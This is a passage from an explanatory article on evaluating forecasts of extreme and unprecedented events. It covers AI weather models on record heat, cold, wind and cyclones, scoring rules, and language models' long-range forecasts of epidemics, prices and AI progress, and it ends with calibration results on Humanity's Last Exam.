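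In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang (lead author of the original study) and colleagues (2026) counted the false alarms. They compared HRES with three AI models on records in 2022, forecast one to ten days ahead. The table converts their rates for heat into numbers per 1,000 records that occurred.

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
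|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1,521 | 531 | 990 | 469 |
| GraphCast | 599 | 301 | 298 | 699 |
| Aurora | 380 | 268 | 112 | 732 |
| Pangu-Weather | 366 | 184 | 182 | 816 |

HRES caught about twice as many records as Aurora but gave nearly nine times as many false alarms. Switching from Aurora to HRES would avoid 263 misses and add 878 false alarms. For people who take both forecasts at face value, HRES is the better choice if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Otherwise, Aurora is better.

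Any scoring rule weights the two sides of this trade-off, often without the weighting being stated. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally came first, as in the original study. They then scored all days with a version of squared error that gives weight only to values beyond the record, and HRES came last at longer lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it is for). This second score also favors one side, since it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

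Their third method corrected each model's systematic errors before scoring it. If a forecast of 38°C has often preceded a record, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning even though 38°C is below the record. After this correction, the four models' scores were much closer together. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) had used the method on 2020 data and found that GraphCast beat HRES for every type of monthly record and every lead time they examined. But they fitted the corrections to the same data they scored, so the results show how much information the forecasts contained, not how well anyone would have used it at the time.

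### A score for the tail

Probabilistic models avoid part of the dilemma because they don't have to reduce a forecast to one number. They produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible futures, and the forecast probability of a record is the share of those futures that break it. A good ensemble can average 38°C and still include an 8% chance of a record.

To score such forecasts on extremes without rewarding false alarms, both October studies use a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score. For a forecast of high temperatures it is

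$$S = \int_{u}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be $z$ or lower, $x$ is the actual temperature, and the second term is 1 if $x$ was at or below $z$ and 0 if not. For each temperature above the record, this takes the squared error of the forecast probability, as in the Brier score, and then adds up the results. A lower score is better. Every day counts, including days without a record, and the score is a proper scoring rule.

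In the town example, a forecaster who gives the true probabilities every day scores 0.113 on average and the alarmist scores 1.44, so the alarmist no longer wins. But a forecaster who predicts 38°C with complete certainty, giving a record no chance, scores 0.120, only slightly worse than the honest one. Nearly all of the honest forecaster's score, and all of the other's, comes from the 8 record days, when forecasting an 8% chance of a record scored little better than forecasting none. If an event is rare and nobody can tell beforehand which days will bring it, this score barely penalizes a forecaster who never predicts it.

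### Probabilistic forecasts of the 2022 records

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI systems with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. The AI systems were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. The study tested forecasts two to ten days ahead for land outside Antarctica in 2022, a year none of the AI systems had trained on. It defined records separately for each grid cell and calendar month, using data from 1979 to 2021.

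To see what happens further out, they measured how far beyond its record each value went:

$$d = \frac{x - r}{s}$$

Here $r$ is the old record for the month and $s$ is the standard deviation of that month's highest temperature from year to year. If the July record is 40°C and $s$ is 1.5°C, a depth of 2 means 43°C.

For heat two days ahead, the AI systems' tail scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's at the old record and 55% to 62% better at a depth of 2. Ten days ahead, they were 2% to 10% better at the record and 26% to 46% better at a depth of 2. For cold two days ahead, they were 34% to 41% better at the record, but three of the four systems lost some of that advantage further out. For wind two days ahead, three systems were 16% to 19% better at the record, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. By ten days, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were slightly worse than the physics ensemble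 for wind at a depth of 2.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, studied heat on a finer grid, with records from 1979 to 2017. They tested WeatherNext 2 and the full-size GenCast, in the version that runs on live data. For forecasts made three days ahead of whether a record would fall, the two models' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics ensemble's. Weather services usually correct their raw forecasts statistically, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected physics ensemble, which improved on the raw one by 14%.

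Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. These percentages cover only records that occurred, so an ensemble that always ran too hot would do well on this measure. The two AI models also had better Brier scores, which don't have that weakness, and this makes the result more convincing.

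These studies are good evidence against the broad claim that AI models fail once the weather passes a historical record. For heat, the AI ensembles were a better choice than ECMWF's 2022 physics ensemble. ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid, so the comparison may be different now.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

No instrument measures the weather everywhere, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. Two reconstructions are common. ERA5 covers the decades since 1979 and uses a single, older version of ECMWF's model on a grid of about 31 km. HRES-fc0 consists of the starting state of each operational high-resolution forecast, made with a newer version of the model on a grid of about 9 km.

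ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often differ on whether a record was broken. On Wessel and colleagues' grid, ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. So about half of the records in ERA5 were not records in HRES-fc0, although many of the mismatches were close to each other in place and time.

This is enough to reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues took forecasts for 2020 from HRES and the three models in the original Zhang study, selected the heat records in ERA5, and measured the typical error (root mean squared error, in degrees) against each dataset in turn:

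| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

Both columns cover the same forecasts and events, but HRES is worst in one and best in the other because each type of model does well against the dataset it resembles. The AI models learned from ERA5, while HRES-fc0 comes from the same physics-based model as the HRES forecasts. For wind, however, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records against either dataset, although selecting only observed records favours HRES, as the forecaster's dilemma predicts.

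The probabilistic systems' scores also depend on which dataset is used as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2, which its developers had adjusted to that dataset after the main training, scored 31% better than the physics ensemble for temperature overall. The other three systems scored 43% to 61% worse than the ensemble. The systems mostly kept their advantage on extreme heat when HRES-fc0 was the truth, but for three of them it appeared only at temperatures well above the old record.

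Wessel and colleagues found that against ERA5 their two AI systems lost most of their lead on heat records, and for forecasts three days ahead they fell behind the physics ensemble. They then turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Both reconstructions use station data, but neither AI system had trained on the stations directly. On station records, the AI systems' Brier scores were 7% and 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours, and 16% and 19% better at 84 hours. (Most land is in darkness at the first of these times and in daylight at the second.)

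The station results are the best evidence that the AI advantage on record heat is real, but they also show that both kinds of forecast often predicted too little heat. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% or 63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a station measures one spot, while the forecast gives an average over a grid cell. The same mismatch affects anyone who wants to know how hot it will get on their own street.

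### Better than the alternative, but is it calibrated?

A skill score compares two forecasters, so it doesn't measure whether either one's probabilities are right. A system that gives an event twice its true probability is wrong, but it can still be much more skilful than one that gives the event eight times its true probability.

Both groups checked the probabilities by comparing how often records fell with how often the forecasts implied they would. At the old record, Wessel and colleagues found close agreement for the AI systems. The ratio of forecast to observed frequency, where 1 is perfect, was about 1.03 for WeatherNext 2 and 1.05 for GenCast, compared with 0.68 for the physics ensemble and 1.39 for its statistically corrected version. The AI systems' forecasts of how far temperatures would go beyond the record were also close to what happened. These results are evidence that the AI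 systems are calibrated just past the edge of the historical data, at least when HRES-fc0 is treated as the truth.

The agreement disappears for heat further beyond the record. The table shows the ratios Van Velthoven and colleagues found for heat at least two standard deviations beyond the record, forecast two days ahead, with ERA5 as the truth. The last column applies each ratio to the 28 such cases in the data, which gives only a rough count because the study weights cells by area.

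| System | Forecast frequency ÷ observed frequency | Approximate number of cases forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 8.31 | 233 |
| GenCast-mini | 2.52 | 71 |
| U-Cast | 2.22 | 62 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.68 | 19 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 0.64 | 18 |

All four AI systems scored far better than the physics ensemble on extreme heat, but two predicted it more than twice as often as it occurred, and the other two predicted it about a third less often than it occurred. If these ratios applied to every forecast, they could mislead a city that should open emergency cooling centres whenever the chance of such heat is above 1%. When the true chance was 1.2%, WeatherNext 2 would forecast about 0.8% and the centres would stay closed. When the true chance was 0.5%, GenCast-mini would forecast about 1.3% and the city would open them unnecessarily. Because the errors go in opposite directions, no general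 rule can correct AI forecasts of extreme heat.

Even a ratio of exactly 1 would not prove calibration, because errors in different regions can cancel, as they did in the invented record of 1,000 answers.

The score for deep heat records covered about 4.8 million combinations of place and time, only 28 of which had heat this extreme. On those 28, three of the four AI systems scored worse than the physics ensemble. They did better overall because they gave fewer false alarms in the other cases. Avoiding false alarms is a real part of forecasting rare events, and the physics ensemble, which predicted such heat eight times too often, was bound to score well on the few cases that occurred. But the 55% to 62% improvement doesn't mean that the AI systems were better at predicting extreme heat when it occurred. They were better at predicting extreme cold. On the 203 cases of equally extreme cold,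 all four did better than the physics ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's average tail score was roughly half the ensemble's.

Part of the factor of 8.31 may come from the data. The records and the outcomes both come from ERA5, but the physics ensemble runs a newer model with a slightly different climate. A small systematic temperature difference could therefore push many of the ensemble's forecasts over a threshold that ERA5 rarely crosses. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain some of the AI systems' growing advantage for heat.

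### Twenty-eight cases

The number of scored cases falls quickly as the heat becomes more extreme. In 2022, 5,129 cases passed the old record for the month. Of these, 610 passed it by at least one standard deviation, 28 by two, 4 by two and a half, and none by three.

The 28 cases are also not independent. Each is a single grid cell at a single time, but heatwaves cover large areas for several days. One heatwave that affected seven neighbouring cells on four days could produce all 28. The study doesn't count separate weather events, and Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that neighbouring cases may belong to the same event. If the 28 cases came from three or four heatwaves, a ratio such as 0.68 or 2.52 could easily have been different in another year.

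Even in weather forecasting, with millions of scored cases a year, there is very little evidence about calibration for events far beyond the historical record. The 2022 data can show that a factor of eight is probably too high, but they can't distinguish a well-calibrated system from one that is wrong by half. More years of data would help, and so would simulations of extreme weather that could have happened but didn't.

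### Cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored each forecast of a storm's path by how much probability it assigned to the area around the storm's actual position.

In 2025, WeatherNext 2 did better than the physics ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms that qualified for this comparison, and GenCast did better on 78%. The average difference in score means that WeatherNext 2 put roughly two and a half times as much probability density at the storm's true position as the physics ensemble did. The results were closer in the earlier years, when GenCast did better on 68% of 106 storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

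Both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds of the 2025 storms in the first days of the forecast. Chalumeau and colleagues also tested calibration by ranking the actual wind at each location among the ensemble members. In a calibrated ensemble, every rank is equally likely. The actual wind fell outside the range of the AI ensembles too often, so their forecasts were overconfident, while the physics ensemble spread its forecasts too widely. The AI forecast of a storm's path is the better guide for deciding where to evacuate, but its range of wind speeds is not a reliable basis for deciding how strong a sea wall or a roof has to be.

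These figures also have limits. The path score includes only ensemble members in which tracking software found the storm, and it does not measure false alarms, because every case is a storm that formed. Most importantly, the storms were not unprecedented, since the AI models' training data included many cyclones. The study therefore shows how the models handle rare and violent weather, which is easier than handling weather of a new kind.

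### A local record and an unfamiliar atmosphere

In July 2022, the United Kingdom recorded 40°C for the first time. Wessel and colleagues found that, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member of the physics ensemble was below the temperature London reached on 19 July, while the AI systems, particularly GenCast, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it.

Temperatures of 40°C were unprecedented for Britain but are common in other parts of the world. An AI model trained on global data has learned from many examples of how air becomes that hot, and it may only need to apply them in a new place. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record can resemble conditions elsewhere in the model's training data, and that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

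Sun and colleagues trained some versions of FourCastNet without strong cyclones in just one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, and one version without strong cyclones anywhere. The first group kept some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in the basin concerned, presumably because they had learned about strong cyclones from other oceans. The version trained without any strong cyclones showed no such skill. The model could apply what it had learned in one basin to another, but it could not work out from weak storms how a very strong one would behave.

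That fits both the defenders' argument that a system can handle a new case made of familiar parts and the critics' argument that a good record doesn't show how a system will do on kinds of cases the record never included. The studies of 2022 mostly test new cases made of familiar parts. None of them measured how far the record-breaking weather was from everything in the global training data, so the good results for heat could come entirely from places whose record temperatures were normal for summer somewhere else.

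FourCastNet is an older deterministic model, and newer probabilistic systems might do better on the same test. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining models without extreme events as one way to find out. The answer matters more as the climate warms, because when the hottest places on Earth break their own records, models have no data from hotter places to learn from.

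## Forecasts of epidemics, bubbles and AI progress

Epidemics, house prices and the AI industry behave less consistently than the atmosphere, which follows the same physical laws even on record-breaking days. Their growth can last for months and then stop within weeks. Language models now match very good human forecasters in tournaments, but those results don't show how well the models forecast when an established pattern breaks. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested this on simulated and real data and found that when accelerating growth ended, more capable models tended to make worse long-range forecasts than less capable ones.

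### Simulated civilizations

Some of the tests used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60, gave the models a written report on its history, and asked for forecasts 30 to 210 turns ahead. For each quantity, such as the size of a treasury, a model gave five values it considered 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% likely to exceed the outcome. The games were new, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training.

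The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities over the full range of outcomes. The tail score from the weather studies does the same, but only for outcomes above a lower limit. A lower CRPS is again better.

Among 28 models, those that scored higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, tended to forecast better at the shortest horizon and worse at the longest. On a scale from −1 (more capable models always forecast worse) to +1 (they always forecast better), the rank correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. The 95% confidence interval for the longest horizon runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so it only just excludes zero.

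The reversal appeared in quantities that can collapse. Treasuries ended more than 40% below their peak in 91% of the worlds, and territory, population and the number of cities also often fell. At the longest horizon, all four had negative correlations, but only the treasury correlation was statistically significant on its own. The number of technologies, which can't fall, had a positive correlation.

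Most of the error was in the upper tail. For the 90% level, the correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10% level stayed roughly flat. More capable models raised their upper estimates to follow the growth, and when the growth ended, those estimates were far too high.

### Simulated epidemics

A game has many moving parts, so Merrill and colleagues also generated 50 epidemics from a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The number of new infections each day is

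$$\text{new infections} = \beta\,\frac{S\,I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of susceptible people, $I$ the number infected, $N$ the population and $\beta$ the rate of transmission. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention reduced $\beta$ by 30% to 70%. The language models saw only the first 60 days, as a list of unlabelled numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

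The correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62. In a control test where the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop, it was +0.61 (an appendix gives +0.52, which doesn't change the conclusion). A crash alone therefore doesn't make the correlation negative. The researchers did not test growth that kept accelerating, where bold extrapolation might well have produced accurate forecasts.

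They also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without the training that turns a model into an assistant. At the longest horizon, this training made the score at least ten times worse on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but never on the straight-line data. Even after the researchers trimmed the most extreme results, the larger assistant's average score was about 36 quadrillion infections a day, although no simulated population had more than a million people. The models weren't given the population size, but anyone who knew it could have rejected such forecasts.

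### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

The pattern also appeared in real data when the models received only numbers. The last column shows how the correlation changed when the models were told what the numbers represented. That comparison used slightly different sets of models.

| Data | Correlation, numbers only | Change after naming the subject |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | +0.88 |
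| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| Measles in US states, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 | +0.36 |

The researchers chose the first three subjects because they knew the growth trend had broken, so these results can't show how often such failures happen in practice. The measles data are more informative about that because they include every usable season before the vaccine, mild or severe, for a total of 1,339 combinations of state and season from 1928 to 1962. The more capable models were again better at short range, with a correlation of +0.64 for measles forecasts two weeks ahead.

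Naming COVID-19 made the more capable models better forecasters again, but the prompt also included the country and the starting date. A model trained on text about the pandemic could partly recall what happened, which would not be possible with a new disease. On the measles data, telling the models only that the numbers described a communicable disease moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

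Knowing about the crises did not help the models forecast hyperinflation. When the researchers asked four models directly what had been happening in each economy, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them, but its forecasts still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were roughly seven million times too high.

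### Better calibrated, with worse scores

More capable models were better calibrated in one respect. For measles 16 weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have, so the typical forecast was much too low. This share tended to be closer to 90% for more capable models, with a correlation of +0.54 between the share and capability. Calibration at a given percentile depends on how often outcomes exceed it, while CRPS also depends on how far away they are.

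A small number of enormous overestimates are probably the main reason for the worse scores. Several of the more capable models had average measles scores above 100,000 cases, while some of the best-scoring models averaged about 400. Merrill and colleagues instead attribute the worse scores mainly to ordinary seasons, in which the outcome stayed well below the raised upper estimate. But such seasons were a minority if about four in five measles outcomes were above that estimate.

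The lower tail was also unreliable. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports that at the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries in the game ended below the level that a model had given them a 90% chance of exceeding. More capable models were no better calibrated in this tail.

### How a yes-or-no record hides the failure

Suppose that a disease is causing 1,000 cases a week and spreading. In 80% of outbreaks like this one, there will be 2,000 weekly cases two months later, and in the other 20% there will be 500. Three forecasters give probabilities for each number of cases, and we score them on the question of whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, then on the full range:

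| Forecaster | 500 cases | 2,000 cases | 50,000 cases | Brier score, "more than 1,000?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.16 | 240 |
| Cautious | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 375 |
| Bold | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.16 | 2,160 |

On the yes-or-no question, the bold forecaster says 80% and the event happens 80% of the time, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score also equals the ideal forecaster's. But the bold forecaster gives a 20% chance to an outbreak 25 times larger than any that occurs. This adds a squared error of 0.2² at every level between 2,000 and 50,000 cases, which raises the CRPS by 0.04 × 48,000, or 1,920. A health service that trusted the yes-or-no record might build emergency hospitals it did not need.

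Adding a question about a higher threshold doesn't necessarily help. On whether there will be more than 10,000 cases, the bold forecaster scores 0.04 and the cautious one 0, but the bold forecaster still has the better average over the two questions, 0.10 against 0.125.

Merrill and colleagues found the same conflict in real forecasts. When they converted forecasts for the game's four quantities that could collapse into yes-or-no forecasts, more capable models tended to score better (a correlation of +0.50). When they scored the same forecasts with CRPS, more capable models tended to score worse (−0.51). On the measles data, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold tried, the highest of which was above 90% of outcomes. The researchers recommend scoring either the full range or many thresholds in the upper tail. Their measles results suggest that those thresholds would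 have to be higher than nearly all recorded outcomes, a range that a forecaster's past yes-or-no questions are least likely to cover.

The scale also affects how bad the bold forecast looks. CRPS measures errors in number of cases, so huge overestimates dominate it. If we score the logarithm of the number of cases, only ratios matter, and the cautious and bold forecasters are almost tied at 0.347 and 0.351. Raw cases are the right unit for someone buying vaccines, since the cost rises with each case. Someone who only needs the order of magnitude might reasonably find the bold forecast no worse than the cautious one.

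### Limits of the evidence

Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 in modern data and +0.22 in historical data, neither distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues had decided before testing either disease that accelerating growth triggers the reversal, and they think influenza rises too little before it falls. That explanation is plausible, but it means a user has to judge whether a new disease will behave like measles or influenza before knowing how to treat a model's forecast.

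Outside the game, nearly all the models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The researchers repeated part of the measles test with extended reasoning for three of the strongest models, and the long-range correlations changed by less than 0.03. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default in the game, the correlation was −0.56, which was stronger than for the whole group but not statistically significant with so few models. More reasoning therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem, but nobody has tested this thoroughly.

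The newest model in the forecasting study was Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. The decline had not reversed at the top of the study's range, but *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) showed that a decline with size can reverse in still larger models. There also seems to be no independent replication of the forecasting study or published reply to it so far, and *ForecastBench-Sim* comes from the same three researchers.

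Finally, most of the tests did not give language models the kind of information they use best. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) find no proof that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialized programs. They see more value in combining numbers with news, such as a report of an outbreak not yet reflected in the case counts. A system with access to news and a proper epidemic model might avoid the failure, but its stated probabilities would still need full-range scoring before anyone could rely on them for planning.

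### Why forecasts of AI progress have been too low

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly made the opposite mistake, expecting too little growth. In an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual scores were at the far upper end of what both groups had considered possible. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

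The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had a similar result. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH and on two tests of knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, even though the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about as accurate as the subject experts across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

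A survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 gives a less one-sided picture. These are the median forecasts and outcomes that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists:

| Quantity | Around the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
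| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the seven medians were too low, two of them only slightly. If each median had an even chance of being too low, at least five of the seven would be too low about 23% of the time, so this is not evidence of a general bias. But the forecasters expected unusually fast AI progress, with half of them expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and they still predicted only about half of the actual revenue. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was around $6.4 billion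 at the end of 2024, and even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

Astral Codex Ten writes that top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that in 2026 AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. This account is second-hand, so it is harder to check and weaker evidence than the benchmark scores.

### One error or many?

Some experts reply that all these misses may amount to a single miss. A forecaster who is 95% confident should still be wrong 5% of the time, and because AI capabilities tend to improve together, one surprise could cause many forecasts to fail. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three benchmarks a 10% chance of exceeding some high score. All three would exceed it one time in 1,000 if the benchmarks were independent, but one time in ten if they always moved together.

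This is a good explanation for several misses in the same set of forecasts, such as the three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. It is a weaker explanation for misses that continue after forecasters have seen the earlier results. Let $q_t$ be the level that a forecaster gives a 10% chance of being exceeded in year $t$, and $x_t$ the outcome. If the forecaster is calibrated given everything known at the time, then

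$$P(x_t > q_t \mid \text{all earlier outcomes}) = 0.1$$

and the chance of exceeding the level in $k$ years in a row is $0.1^k$. This holds even if fast progress in one year makes fast progress in the next more likely, because a calibrated forecaster has already raised $q_t$ to allow for that. Two such misses in a row should happen only 1% of the time. The superforecasters in Steinhardt's experiment had a year of results to learn from and remained too low, which suggests that they updated too little.

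People also remember failed forecasts better than accurate ones, so a list of misses exaggerates the problem. The 2025 survey suggests that forecasters who expect fast progress can get benchmarks roughly right. If the misses really were one large error, we would have very little evidence about how reliable the next forecast of AI progress will be.

AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models were overconfident about scientific advances more broadly and predicted dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o, both now old models. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling a forecasting system to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because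 the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

No simple correction works for both epidemics and AI. Assuming that growth will slow would have improved the hyperinflation forecasts but made the AI revenue forecasts even worse. Anyone adjusting a model's confidence has to know whether growth is about to slow, which is usually what they needed the forecast to find out.

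### Replaying the world

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the question behind a policy decision. For example, if a bad economy helps the Democrats win elections, the economy may tend to do worse when they win, even if their victory does no harm. A conditional forecast estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of $Y$ in cases where $X$ happens, while a causal forecast estimates $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, the chance of $Y$ if someone makes $X$ happen. No one can score a causal forecast directly, because we see only what followed the choice that was made, not what would have followed the alternatives.

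In a game, researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. Lee and colleagues did this twice, once switching a civilization's government to a republic and once adding 500 gold to its treasury. On average, all nine models forecast the altered worlds somewhat better when they were told about the change. But in a separate check on the switch to a republic, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A meaningless condition in the same place left its score almost unchanged, so the conditional wording did not cause the decline. The researchers treat these experiments as demonstrations, and the conflicting results don't settle whether models can forecast the effects of an intervention.

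They also propose replaying the same position many times with different random numbers, then comparing a forecast with how often the event happens. If a model gives an event a 10% chance and it happens in 30 of 100 replays, the forecast is clearly wrong, since the sampling error is only about 5 points. This would measure the accuracy of a stated probability for a single situation, which a track record can't do. It would also avoid the reference class problem, because the replays would be the reference class.

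The drawback is that Freeciv is a simulated world with fixed rules and opponents that don't adapt as people do. Models that did well in the game also tended to do well on real questions in ForecastBench, but the correlation was only 0.43. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark based on Freeciv, warns that good performance does not validate policy advice for human societies. Simulated epidemics with realistic human behaviour might be a better test for public health, but the results would depend on how well the designers understood that behaviour.

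### Models that have never read about the present

A more basic problem with long-range forecasts is that scoring them can take twenty years. *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests training a model only on text up to a past date, such as 2019, and scoring its forecasts against what happened in the following years. The training text would contain nothing about the pandemic, so the model's forecasts would be genuine predictions rather than recall.

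This kind of training has no easy substitute. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine ordinary models on 470 resolved questions and found that instructing them to use only what people knew before a given date did not reproduce real ignorance. Relying on a developer's stated cutoff date is also risky. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that later information can enter through user feedback or the instructions that a developer adds to each conversation.

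Several groups have now trained language models only on text from before a cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes similar chat models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a much earlier cutoff. Its developers checked for leaks by asking it about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, since a model that can describe an event after its cutoff must have seen later text. The check is informative only if the model can also describe events before its cutoff, because a model that can't describe any history would pass.

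These models are a start, but they can't yet show how far to trust a leading system's long-range forecasts. The DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. If greater capability can make long-range forecasts worse, as it did in the simulated epidemics, good results from a small model may not carry over to a large one. There is also only one history to test against, so ten-year forecasts from 2013, 2014 and 2015 would cover mostly the same years and the same pandemic, even though they would produce thousands of scored answers.

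## Confidence on expert exams and open research problems

The answers to exam questions are already known, so a model's responses can be scored without the long wait that forecasts require. *Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-known test of this kind for AI models. Its 2,500 public questions range from advanced mathematics to the inscription on a Roman tombstone. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the exam with nearly 1,000 subject experts.

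The experts wrote questions with short, definite answers that a web search wouldn't quickly find. Several leading models then answered each question. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Human experts then chose the final set in two rounds of review.

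To measure calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam*, evaluators ask each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the official one. According to Scale AI's leaderboard, the models tested at the exam's release got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80%. By 24 November 2026, the top-ranked model got 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39%, and the second-ranked model got 46.5% right with an error of 20%.

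### How to read a calibration error of 39%

These errors are root-mean-square figures, so they don't directly give a model's average confidence. But they do limit it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the root-mean-square gap:

$$\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m) \;\le\; \mathrm{RMS}$$

Average confidence is therefore at most accuracy plus the calibration error. By the same reasoning, it is at least accuracy minus the error. When accuracy is very low, a different lower limit is more useful. Confidence and accuracy both lie between 0 and 1, so the squared gap in a bin can't exceed their sum. Averaging over the bins gives

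$$\mathrm{conf} \;\ge\; \mathrm{RMS}^2 - \mathrm{acc}$$

The table applies these limits to several models. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro come from a list of *Humanity's Last Exam* results from May 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 77% to 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 61% to 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 0% to 75% |
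| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 0% to 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 6% to 82% |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 16% to 94% |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 27% to 67% |
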